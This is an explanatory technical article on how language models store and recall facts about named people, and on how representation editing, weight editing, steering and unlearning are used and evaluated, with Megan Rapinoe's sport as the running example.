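# Editing a language model's internal representations to change what it says about named people and things

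## How a language model recalls facts about a named person

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. By training on a large part of the public internet, the network learns many facts, which it uses to make these predictions. After "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", the most likely next word is "soccer", because a great many web pages mention that Rapinoe played for the United States at four World Cups. Researchers call a stored link like this a factual association and write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Megan Rapinoe, plays, soccer).

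An experimenter may want the model to answer "tennis" instead of "soccer", however the question is worded, to test whether one fact can change without damaging related facts. A person with a privacy complaint may want the model to give no information about them. A user may paste in a short story in which Rapinoe is a tennis player and ask about it, in which case the model should answer from the story, and its memory of soccer interferes. Replacing a fact, suppressing it and following a supplied text are separate tasks, and a method that succeeds at one may fail at the others. Representation editing methods attempt all three by changing the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Which numbers to change depends on how the model gets from the name to the sport. Researchers now have a fairly detailed account of that process, though it is less tidy than the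 one they had in 2023.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models used in much of the early work, have 48 and 28 layers respectively. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

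A layer never throws a hidden state away and starts again. It adds to it. For token i at layer ℓ,

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where a comes from the layer's attention block and m from its MLP block. The running sum has the name residual stream. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then copies in a weighted mix of information from those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next one.

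Information moves between token positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. So in "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", the hidden states over the name contain nothing about the question that follows. The information the model gathers there has to be usable whether the question is about her sport, her birthplace or her university.

### From the name to the sport

Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see which parts mattered. In their account, early layers first add many facts about the person to the model's representation of the name's last token. Next, information about the relation ("plays the sport of") reaches the final token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then carry the matching attribute from the name to that final token, where it becomes the answer.

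Researchers examined what a name's hidden state contains by converting it into a ranking over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output. For the American football player Joe Montana, "NFL", "quarterback", "football" and "retired" were near the top of the ranking from GPT-J's layer 22. Averaged over many subjects, close to half of the top fifty tokens at the last token of the name appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject, a far higher share than at other positions. Most of this subject-related information comes from the MLP blocks. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut the share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30 percent.

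To study the later steps, the researchers blocked the final token from attending to chosen words over a window of layers. Blocking the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent and had its effect in earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the final token before the information about the name does. In 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention block wrote an update to the final token whose top-ranked word was the answer. That word ranked around 1,000th on average in the name's own hidden state, so the attention heads were selecting the answer from the information there.

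Both sites have also been found in other models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already found the early one by causal tracing, which damages the input and then restores one internal state at a time. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports both sites in every language model it tested. It also reports that three LLaVA models, which accept pictures, used only the late site when a picture replaced the name. This exception matters to anyone who edits at the name.

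The neat division of labour has held up less well. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and found that the answer comes from adding several weak contributions. Some heads promote facts associated with the name, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Other heads respond only to the relation and promote every sport, or every country, whoever the person is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks at the final token further promote the whole category. Often no single contribution is large enough to rank the right answer first, but their sum is.

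For Rapinoe, this suggests that the words "plays the sport of" already make both "tennis" and "soccer" more likely, and that her name then tips the model towards "soccer". Changing only the name's contribution may be enough to make the model answer "tennis". Stopping it from naming any sport is harder, because part of the push towards a sport comes from the other words.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found a related split in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on attention heads' outputs just before the answer to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the classifiers were right 91 percent of the time when given the full outputs, and 65 percent when given only the part that came from the first-named person or thing. The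 name supplies information about the person, while most of the information about what is being asked comes from the rest of the sentence.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) argue against the idea that a given fact is stored in a particular MLP layer. They call this common reading of the early results "simplistic and misleading". Using 2,000 prompts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to still give the same answer. They gave the layers outside the set hidden states from a different person's name, for example Bill Gates's in a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

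The models had usually processed the name after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This took several layers working together, and the set skipped some layers in 79 percent of cases in Qwen and 33 percent in Llama. For about four facts in five, a second, longer and deeper set of layers also produced the same answer. The experiment shows only that these backup routes work when someone forces the computation through them, so it is still unknown whether the model uses them in ordinary operation.

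In one check, they kept the finished hidden state of the name, fed it to all the layers above, and replaced everything below it with another person's data. Llama then stopped giving the right answer in 44.5 percent of cases and Qwen in 56 percent. So later tokens often use information from the name's earlier layers too, and an edit that overwrites one state at one layer may leave the old fact available elsewhere.

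### Facts as directions

To change a fact, an editor must know where it passes through the model, and the fact must have a form that arithmetic can alter. Researchers usually assume that this form is a direction in the space of hidden states, so that the hidden states of soccer players lie further along one direction and those of tennis players lie further along another. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) roughly compares this to a mixing desk, in which each direction is a slider and each attention head or MLP moves some of the sliders up or down. The general claim that models encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

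There are reasons to expect a model to represent features as directions. The residual stream is a sum, and the blocks that read from it begin by multiplying it by a matrix, which is well suited to picking out a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that layers repeatedly rescale their inputs, which may favour features that depend on a vector's direction rather than its length.

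The most direct test on facts comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Everything the model does between the name's hidden state s, at some middle layer, and the final state o that yields the answer is a long non-linear computation. They asked whether, for one relation at a time, a single linear map could stand in for it:

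o ≈ βWs + b

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They averaged W and the offset b over eight example subjects, and set β above 1 because W alone underestimates the size of the change. They then tested the map on new subjects across 47 relations in GPT-J. In 48 percent of the relations, it reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. For "plays the sport of", it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed sharply, perhaps because by then the state serves to predict the next word rather than describe the person.

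The map can also be inverted to edit the model's answer. If o′ is the final state that gives the answer "guitar", then adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the hidden state of Miles Davis should change the model's answer from trumpet to guitar (the experiments used an approximate inverse). For nearly every relation, such edits succeeded more often than the map predicted answers correctly, so a relation can be linear enough for edits to work even when the map predicts its answers poorly.

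Some relations are barely linear. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched GPT-J's answers more than 6 percent of the time, although the model named 69 of them correctly. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and also found a large gap between relations, with 87.5 percent agreement for a country's capital and 7.5 percent for a person's father.

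They propose that linearity depends less on the relation than on what the model already encodes about the name. They took the hidden state of each name under the neutral prompt "… is known for", which mentions no relation, and measured how highly a linear readout ranked the answer that the model would later give. Across 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation-specific map worked. This is only a correlation, and it weakens for relations with very few possible answers or hundreds of them. But the explanation fits a smaller test on 24 athletes, in which the map for sport gave the right answer for 22, and a version that took its information about the athlete from the neutral prompt did so for 21. Rapinoe's sport is therefore close to the best case for this kind of editing, and her father's name would be close to the worst.

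When Rohweder and colleagues read out the hidden state for Barry Sobel, a lesser-known actor, the top words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which are associated with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The last tokens of a name seem to dominate its representation, so an edit aimed at an obscure person may start from the representation of someone better known with the same surname.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that in an idealised transformer with N subjects and R relations, a vector whose width grows only as R times the logarithm of N can hold every attribute of a subject, and a small MLP can select the attribute for a given relation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that models store features linearly from the claim, often conflated with it, that later layers can retrieve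 them linearly. It shows that even when both hold, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons.

A space of a few thousand dimensions cannot hold a direction for every feature with all of them at right angles to one another, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn that pushing along one direction can therefore shift other features as well, and that several edits together may amplify or cancel one another. They find much better support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong form, that all are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for language models.

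### Four ways to change the answer

The simplest way to make a model say that Rapinoe plays tennis is to state this in the prompt and tell the model to answer accordingly. This needs no access to the model's internals, and its effect lasts only while the text remains in the prompt. The model can also fail to use the information it is given. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, gave GPT-J a sentence about a woman called Anita and her law office, and the model went on to describe her as a nurse. Across 5,000 such sentences, GPT-J ranked the right occupation first among 28 only 55 percent of the time. GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make the same mistake.

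Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the new fact, which permanently changes its weights. It is hard to keep this change from affecting other facts. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on single false statements, the edit succeeded every time. But on prompts about similar subjects, the original model rated the true answer as more likely than the new one in 83 percent of cases, and the fine-tuned model did so in only 10 percent. Limiting how far the weights could move preserved the answers about similar subjects, but the edit then worked on only about half of the paraphrases.

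Weight editing tries to change the stored fact and nothing else. The method that Meng and colleagues devised, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of one MLP block as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the block's internal activation at the last token of the name, averaged over some fifty random lead-in texts. An optimiser then searches for an output vector z that makes the model say "tennis", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Megan Rapinoe is a". Finally ROME replaces W with

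Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (z − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises how keys are distributed in ordinary text. The formula forces Ŵk = z and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is a column times a row. On GPT-J the new fact held in 99 percent of paraphrases, and the neighbours' score fell only from 83 to 79 percent. But ROME inserts one fact at a time, and in one direction only. A model that now links Rapinoe to tennis will not necessarily list her among tennis players. The edited model can also generate false claims related to the new fact. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL produced text crediting him with the first vaccine. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to many facts at once.

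Representation editing leaves W alone and changes the hidden state on its way through. In its simplest form, activation steering, the operation is

h → h + αv

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A common recipe for v is a difference between hidden states. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* subtracts the state for "Hate" from the state for "Love", and gives "I think dogs are the absolute best" as the sort of continuation that results. With the sign of v reversed, the dogs become "icky". For Rapinoe, v might be the average state of tennis players' names minus the average for soccer players, added at the last token of her name. To suppress a feature, one can remove whatever part of h lies along v:

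h → h − (hᵀv / |v|²) v

In code this is a hook, a small function that intercepts one layer's output and passes on an altered copy. Removing the hook restores the original model exactly. To make the change last, one can instead add a fixed steering vector to the bias of an attention or MLP block, which is the constant the block adds to its result. There is then little difference between representation editing and weight editing.

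| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | While the text stays in the input | Delete the text | Ordinary use |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights | Permanently | Restore a saved copy | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| Weight editing (ROME, MEMIT) | A few weight matrices | Permanently | Restore the old matrices | Weights and internal activations |
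| Representation editing | Hidden states during a run | While the hook is in place | Remove the hook | Control of the running model |

The requirement in the last column excludes many users. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's chat window or programming interface normally cannot attach a hook, so in practice only people who run open-weight models and companies that run closed ones can edit representations. All the experiments above used open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

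Making the edit reversible also has drawbacks. The edited fact exists only in the hook, so the hook must run at the right token each time the name comes up. Unless it is restricted, the hook changes unrelated text as well. The tutorial's version adds the same vector at every token, even in text that has nothing to do with dogs.

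## Stating the edit and the tests it must pass

Researchers write an edit as a change from one subject–relation–object triple to another, (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*), where o* is the new object. The running example becomes (Megan Rapinoe, plays, soccer) → (Megan Rapinoe, plays, tennis). The editor still has to make decisions that this notation doesn't specify.

An instruction to make a model say that Megan Rapinoe plays tennis leaves open whether tennis replaces soccer or is added to it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modifying a stored fact from injecting a new one. A person has only one date of birth, so a new date replaces the old one, but a new sibling should not erase the others. An athlete can play two sports, so whoever requests the Rapinoe edit has to specify that tennis should replace soccer.

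### What else should change

A harder decision is which other answers should change along with the sport. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, a paper on activation steering, state the goal as an optimisation problem. Let f be the original model, f* the edited one, and Xₑ the set of all inputs whose answer the edit should affect. The editor wants to

minimise the average of L(f*(x), y*) over x in Xₑ, subject to f*(x) = f(x) for every x outside Xₑ

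where L measures how far the model's answer is from the wanted answer y*. Often y* differs from o*. If someone asks which body governs Rapinoe's sport, the wanted answer is the International Tennis Federation, and the word "tennis" alone would be wrong.

The tests then depend on where Xₑ ends. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. Changing someone's mother, for example, may change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Changing someone's sport would affect their team, league and playing position, but not their birthplace or parents. The number of affected facts varies greatly. Moving Rome to France changes the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city's inhabitants, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes little. Well-known subjects tend to have more dependent facts, so Rapinoe is a demanding case, although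 her sport is easy to alter.

Some questions have no right answer after the edit. Rapinoe scored the first goal of the 2019 Women's World Cup final. If the edit makes her a tennis player, somebody else scored it or nobody did, and the edit doesn't determine which. An evaluator can leave such questions out or accept "unknown" as correct, but should choose before seeing the results because the choice can matter a lot. Cohen and colleagues counted such replies as failures, and they made up 71 percent of the failures sampled from LLaMA when the new fact was in the prompt.

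### A test sheet for one edit

The sheet below covers the Rapinoe edit. Before using it, an evaluator should check that the unedited model answers every item correctly, which means giving "soccer" or FIFA on the items whose answers the edit should change. If the model never knew who wrote *One Life*, that question can't be used to test whether the edit affects its answer.

| Test | Prompt | Wanted answer after the edit | Metric |
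|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of | Tennis | Efficacy, or accuracy |
| Paraphrase | The sport Megan Rapinoe is famous for is | Tennis | Generality |
| Another soccer player | Alex Morgan plays the sport of | Soccer | Specificity |
| Birthplace | Megan Rapinoe was born in the city of | Redding | Relation specificity |
| Nickname | "Pinoe" plays the sport of | Tennis | Subject aliasing |
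| Two-step question | The world governing body of Megan Rapinoe's sport is | International Tennis Federation | Compositionality I |
| Indirect description | The author of the 2020 memoir *One Life* plays the sport of | Tennis | Compositionality II |
| Challenge | The user disputes "tennis" and asks again | Tennis | Robustness to doubt |
| Biography | Write 300 words on Megan Rapinoe's life | A tennis career, with unrelated facts unchanged | Consistency, fluency, essence and a count of claims |

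The two kinds of composition differ in where the edited fact sits in the chain. In compositionality I, the model goes from Rapinoe to her new sport, then to a fact about that sport. In compositionality II, the prompt describes Rapinoe without naming her, so the model must first identify her. An edit attached to the last token of her name therefore has nothing to act on.

The birthplace question is also difficult for this kind of edit, but for a different reason. The hidden state over the name is the same whatever question follows, and the edit changes it in the same way each time. Specificity may reveal little about the edit, because many representation editing methods include a scope detector, or gate, which decides for each prompt whether to apply the edit. If the gate stays shut for Alex Morgan, the answer about her cannot change. Scialanga and colleagues note that their specificity scores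 depend mainly on the gate. It is therefore worth recording how often the gate opens by mistake and how much harm the edit does when that happens.

The usual specificity test is also lenient. A model passes if it still considers "soccer" more likely than "tennis" for other soccer players, so a model that now answers "basketball" for all of them can pass. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, show that comparing answers with a fixed reference has problems too. They gave an unedited Llama 3 8B model 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE, an older question-answering dataset. Only about a third of its answers agreed with the reference, so it had no correct knowledge to preserve on the rest. Yet a common token-by-token score was nearly the same for both groups, at 41 percent on the questions the model answered correctly and 38 percent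 on the others.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its former self instead. Their simplest measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token y after a question q:

D = Σ P(y | q) log [P(y | q) / P*(y | q)]

P is the original model's distribution and P* is the edited model's. D is zero if the edit changed nothing and grows as they become more different, even when the top answer stays the same.

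To test robustness to doubt, Scialanga and colleagues use two prompts from earlier work. The first repeats the new answer, objects that it cannot be right and asks for the correct one. The second asserts the old fact, includes an apology that accepts it, and then asks again. Both prompts contain the new answer, "tennis", so a model could pass by copying it. Results in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) suggest that this happens in practice. One of the less successful configurations on GPT-2 XL produced the new answer on 16 percent of direct prompts but on every doubt prompt of the first kind. A doubt score is therefore informative only for edits that already pass the direct prompt.

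### Scoring a whole biography

Researchers have three automatic measures for longer text. Consistency compares the model's text about Rapinoe with reference texts about real tennis players. It uses TF-IDF, which gives most weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare elsewhere, and measures how far the weighted words overlap. Fluency is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences,

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

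where f(k) is the share of the text's sequences that are k. It falls when a model starts writing "tennis tennis tennis". It misses subtler damage. When Meng and colleagues had 15 volunteers compare texts, the volunteers found ROME's somewhat less fluent than a fine-tuned model's, a difference the automatic measures had not picked up.

Hernandez and colleagues added a measure called essence, which tracks how well an edit preserves the subject's identity. They compare what the model writes after "Megan Rapinoe is" before and after the edit, again by weighted word overlap. There is no ideal score, since a good edit must change some of the text, but their baselines give a rough scale. Essence was 40.5 when they stated the new fact in the prompt, and 7.5 when they replaced the subject's name with the name of something that already had the new attribute.

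None of these measures reliably catches a biography that calls Rapinoe a tennis player in its first sentence and says she won the World Cup in its fifth. Someone has to check the claims one by one. In a workable protocol, the edited and unedited models each write perhaps twenty complete biographies from the same prompts, stopping only where the text naturally ends. A person or a second model then splits the texts into single claims and marks which fit the new sport, which still assume the old one, and which changed for no good reason. Biographies from the unedited model also differ from one another, so whoever counts the side effects has to subtract that variation.

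The share of biographies with no trace of the soccer career is more informative than the average share of correct claims, because a single sentence about the World Cup contradicts the edit but would barely change an average over thirty claims.

### CounterFact and RippleEdits

Most published scores for editing single facts come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns a low probability, including the one used in the Rapinoe edit. A typical record has two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects and three prompts for longer text. The neighbours all share the subject's old answer, so Rapinoe's are other soccer players. The original CounterFact has no questions about her birthplace or the governing body of her sport.

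Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to cover such questions. It contains 4,000 edits based on the Wikidata knowledge base: 2,000 recently changed facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. Besides the two compositions, aliasing and relation specificity, it tests logical generalisation (if A is B's sibling, B is A's) and preservation (adding a new sibling should not erase existing ones). All the questions are within two steps of the edited fact. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, uses a tool that generates questions from Wikipedia to test for more distant effects, such as whether removing knowledge of virology also damages knowledge of allergies.

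Two features of RippleEdits make its scores hard to compare. It counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens, so "soccer, not tennis" would pass when the right answer is tennis. It also scores only edits that worked on the direct prompt, so each method is tested on a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) declines to draw strong conclusions from its RippleEdits scores for this reason. The preservation score it reports was also a perfect 1.00 in every condition, so that test could not distinguish the methods.

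Papers also use different names for these tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports preservation as "Forgetfulness" and combines both composition tests under "Reasoning". Hernandez and colleagues measure efficacy on a paraphrase that the editor has not seen, which most other papers would call generality.

### How scoring can inflate success

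Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit meant to replace "soccer" with "tennis" leaves "tennis" at 3 percent, "soccer" at 2 percent and "basketball" at 40 percent. The edit passes, although the model will rarely output "tennis". Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities, which helps reveal weak edits that the pass rate hides. For one early method on GPT-2 XL, 75 percent of paraphrases passed, but the new answer led by only 15 percentage points on average.

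A second problem affects answers of more than one token. In teacher forcing, the scorer gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, which a real user would not do, and checks whether it predicts the next one. A model asked for the governing body of Rapinoe's sport might begin with "FIFA". The scorer marks that token wrong but still supplies "International Tennis", then gives credit if the model continues with "Federation".

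Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the scoring method affects the reported success of edits. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the correct answers one at a time, and scored the results with two methods. The conventional method used teacher forcing, cut the output at the length of the correct answer, and gave partial credit when only some tokens matched. The realistic method let the model write freely until it stopped, then had another language model judge the answer. Average success fell from about 96 percent with the conventional method to 38.5 percent with the realistic one.

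Cutting the output short affected the score more than teacher forcing did, although teacher forcing has attracted most of the criticism. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, letting the model continue from its own tokens lowered the score only from 98.5 to 96.7 percent, while letting it write past the length of the correct answer lowered the score from 95 to 48 percent. One edited model gave the date of April Fools' Day correctly and then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of this drop may come from the model itself, since base models without chat training tend to keep writing after they answer. When the prompt included task instructions, the score fell less, from 78 to 56 percent.

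Yang and colleagues did not test any steering methods. The closest method they tested was GRACE, which keeps the original weights and substitutes stored activations when a query resembles an edited one. It did worst, and its score on Llama 2 fell from 98 percent to about 1 percent, mostly because the model gave the right answer and then went on to write errors. This is a reason to expect trouble with representation edits, since their hooks may stay active while the model writes.

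Scoring differences may also explain why published figures for the same method disagree. For ROME on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Yang and colleagues report 45 percent generality on CounterFact under conventional scoring, Scialanga and colleagues report 68 percent, and Cao and colleagues report 81 percent. Other differences could also contribute, because the samples ranged from 120 to 10,000 edits, and Yang and colleagues used the chat version of the model and a revised version of ROME. A ten-point difference between methods reported in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

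### Tests for suppression

When the aim is to suppress information about a person, there is no o* to look for, so researchers test whether the model behaves as if it had never trained on the data, which is the goal of unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this testable by inventing 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and training models on them. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, a model trained only on the retain set shows how a model behaves without any information about the authors in the forget set.

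Memorisation scores measure how readily the model still produces the answers it was meant to forget, or how much probability it assigns them. The direction of the scale needs checking, because the "Mem" score in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) rises as the model forgets more. Utility scores measure what the model can still do. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes TOFU's utility score as a harmonic mean of scores on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts, so a collapse on any of the three makes the overall score low.

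Forget quality is more complicated. For each question q, the scorer computes a truth ratio

R = [average over wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

where ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the exponents correct for the number of tokens in each answer. A model that knows the answer finds ã much more likely than the alternatives, so R is low. The scorer collects R over the whole forget set, once for the unlearned model and once for the model that never saw the data. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a model passes if p is above 0.05.

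Passing is much easier with a small forget set. A forget set of two authors has only 40 questions, and with 40 ratios from each model, the two curves can differ by up to about 30 percentage points and still pass. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. A pass on the smallest set therefore shows only that a test with little power found no difference.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result also depends on the wording of the reference answer. That paper reports forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, while *SOUL* (2024) uses the same name for one minus a p-value.

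Forget quality penalises refusal by design. Turani and colleagues tried instructing the model to refuse any question about an author it was meant to forget. The instruction left the probability of the true answers largely unchanged, and the p-value was 0.003 on the smallest forget set. For someone who wants a model to stop talking about them, a dependable refusal might be enough, and the better test is whether a determined user can still extract the information.

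MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks separately whether a model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. It also tests the model's general ability and how well the unlearning method handles larger forget sets and repeated requests. RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) is closest to Rapinoe's case. Its targets are 200 famous people, and the unlearning method gets only a name, with no forget set or retain set. Its probes include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, adversarial prompts and questions about closely related subjects. Nobody has a copy of the model trained without a person this famous, so forget quality can't be computed. Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting such a person is a well-defined goal, and expect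 requests to come mainly from people who appear in few documents.

### The prompt-only baseline

Researchers should also run every test on the unedited model, with the new fact stated in the prompt. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact gave the best overall results on RippleEdits. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. In Hernandez and colleagues' work, the equivalent baseline made GPT-J prefer the new answer 80 percent of the time. An edit that needs access to the model's internals is worthwhile only if it does better than this baseline.

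Scialanga and colleagues found that the baseline kept the new answer in at most 4 percent of doubt prompts, where users object to it, on both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. But their prompt did not tell the model to keep asserting the new fact when challenged, and both models were old. A current assistant with that instruction in its system prompt would be a much fairer baseline.

The baseline should also have the same gate as the edit. Cao and colleagues tested a prompting method that adds the new fact and sixteen worked examples. Its specificity was only 17 percent on GPT-2 XL and 34 percent on Llama 2, probably because the prompt included the added text even for unrelated questions. Their own steering method had no effect on such questions when its gate stayed shut. If the baseline includes the added text even when the gate is shut, the comparison attributes the gate's effect to the edit.

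## Choosing the layer and the token to edit

An editor first has to choose which hidden state to change. "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" is about eight tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so even this short prompt has about 250 hidden states. Researchers first tried to narrow the choice by finding where the model stores the old fact and editing there. This helped them choose the token, but it has proved a poor way to choose the layer.

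### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, runs the same prompt through the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The experimenter saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "soccer".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell whom the sentence is about, and the probability of "soccer" usually drops.
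3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The recovery that this one state brings about is its indirect effect:

IE = P(soccer | corrupted, one state restored) − P(soccer | corrupted)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states matter. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the final token of the prompt also had a large effect in the last layers, as expected, since the answer is computed directly from them. At the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

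The state at layer 15 also carries whatever the lower layers added, so a high score there doesn't show that layer 15 itself adds the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored clean states while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a low layer then had almost no effect, while restoring a higher one still worked. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a person at the last token of the name. They also conjectured that any of these blocks could store a given fact equally well.

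To check the results of causal tracing, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" applied ROME at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL. Edits at the last token of the name worked best, and they generalized best at layer 18. That layer is within the region that tracing had picked out, so the two methods agreed on average.

### Why tracing is a poor guide to the layer

Tracing and editing can favor the same layers on average even if tracing doesn't show where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model. Tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, some at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 worked at least as well for those facts. The correlation between a fact's tracing score at layer 6 and the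 success of an edit there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

The researchers then tried to predict edit success, measured as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8 percent.

The first of these figures probably makes the layer look more important than it is. ROME averaged above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation must come from its failure there, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also holds where results varied more. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. One of these tasks only lowered the probability of the true answer, so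 tracing seems no more useful for suppressing a fact than for replacing it. Tracing helped most in a task that imitated tracing, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the name.

Both findings can be true because tracing and editing depend on different things. Tracing identifies states that carry enough information to restore the old answer. An edit has to add enough new information to outweigh the old. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an edit can often do this from a layer that contributes little to the old fact. ROME searches for its new vector with the whole model running, so the search can compensate for any push towards "soccer" from other layers. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, but it fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture about interchangeable middle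 layers and the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues later found in newer models.

The choice of token based on tracing has held up better. ROME works best at the last token of the name, but this is also an average, and none of these studies checked it fact by fact.

Hase and colleagues edited weights in models with at most 6 billion parameters. Their result probably also holds for representation editing, because ROME begins by finding a vector that changes the answer when substituted during a run, and that substitution is a representation edit. The result is less certain to hold for much larger models.

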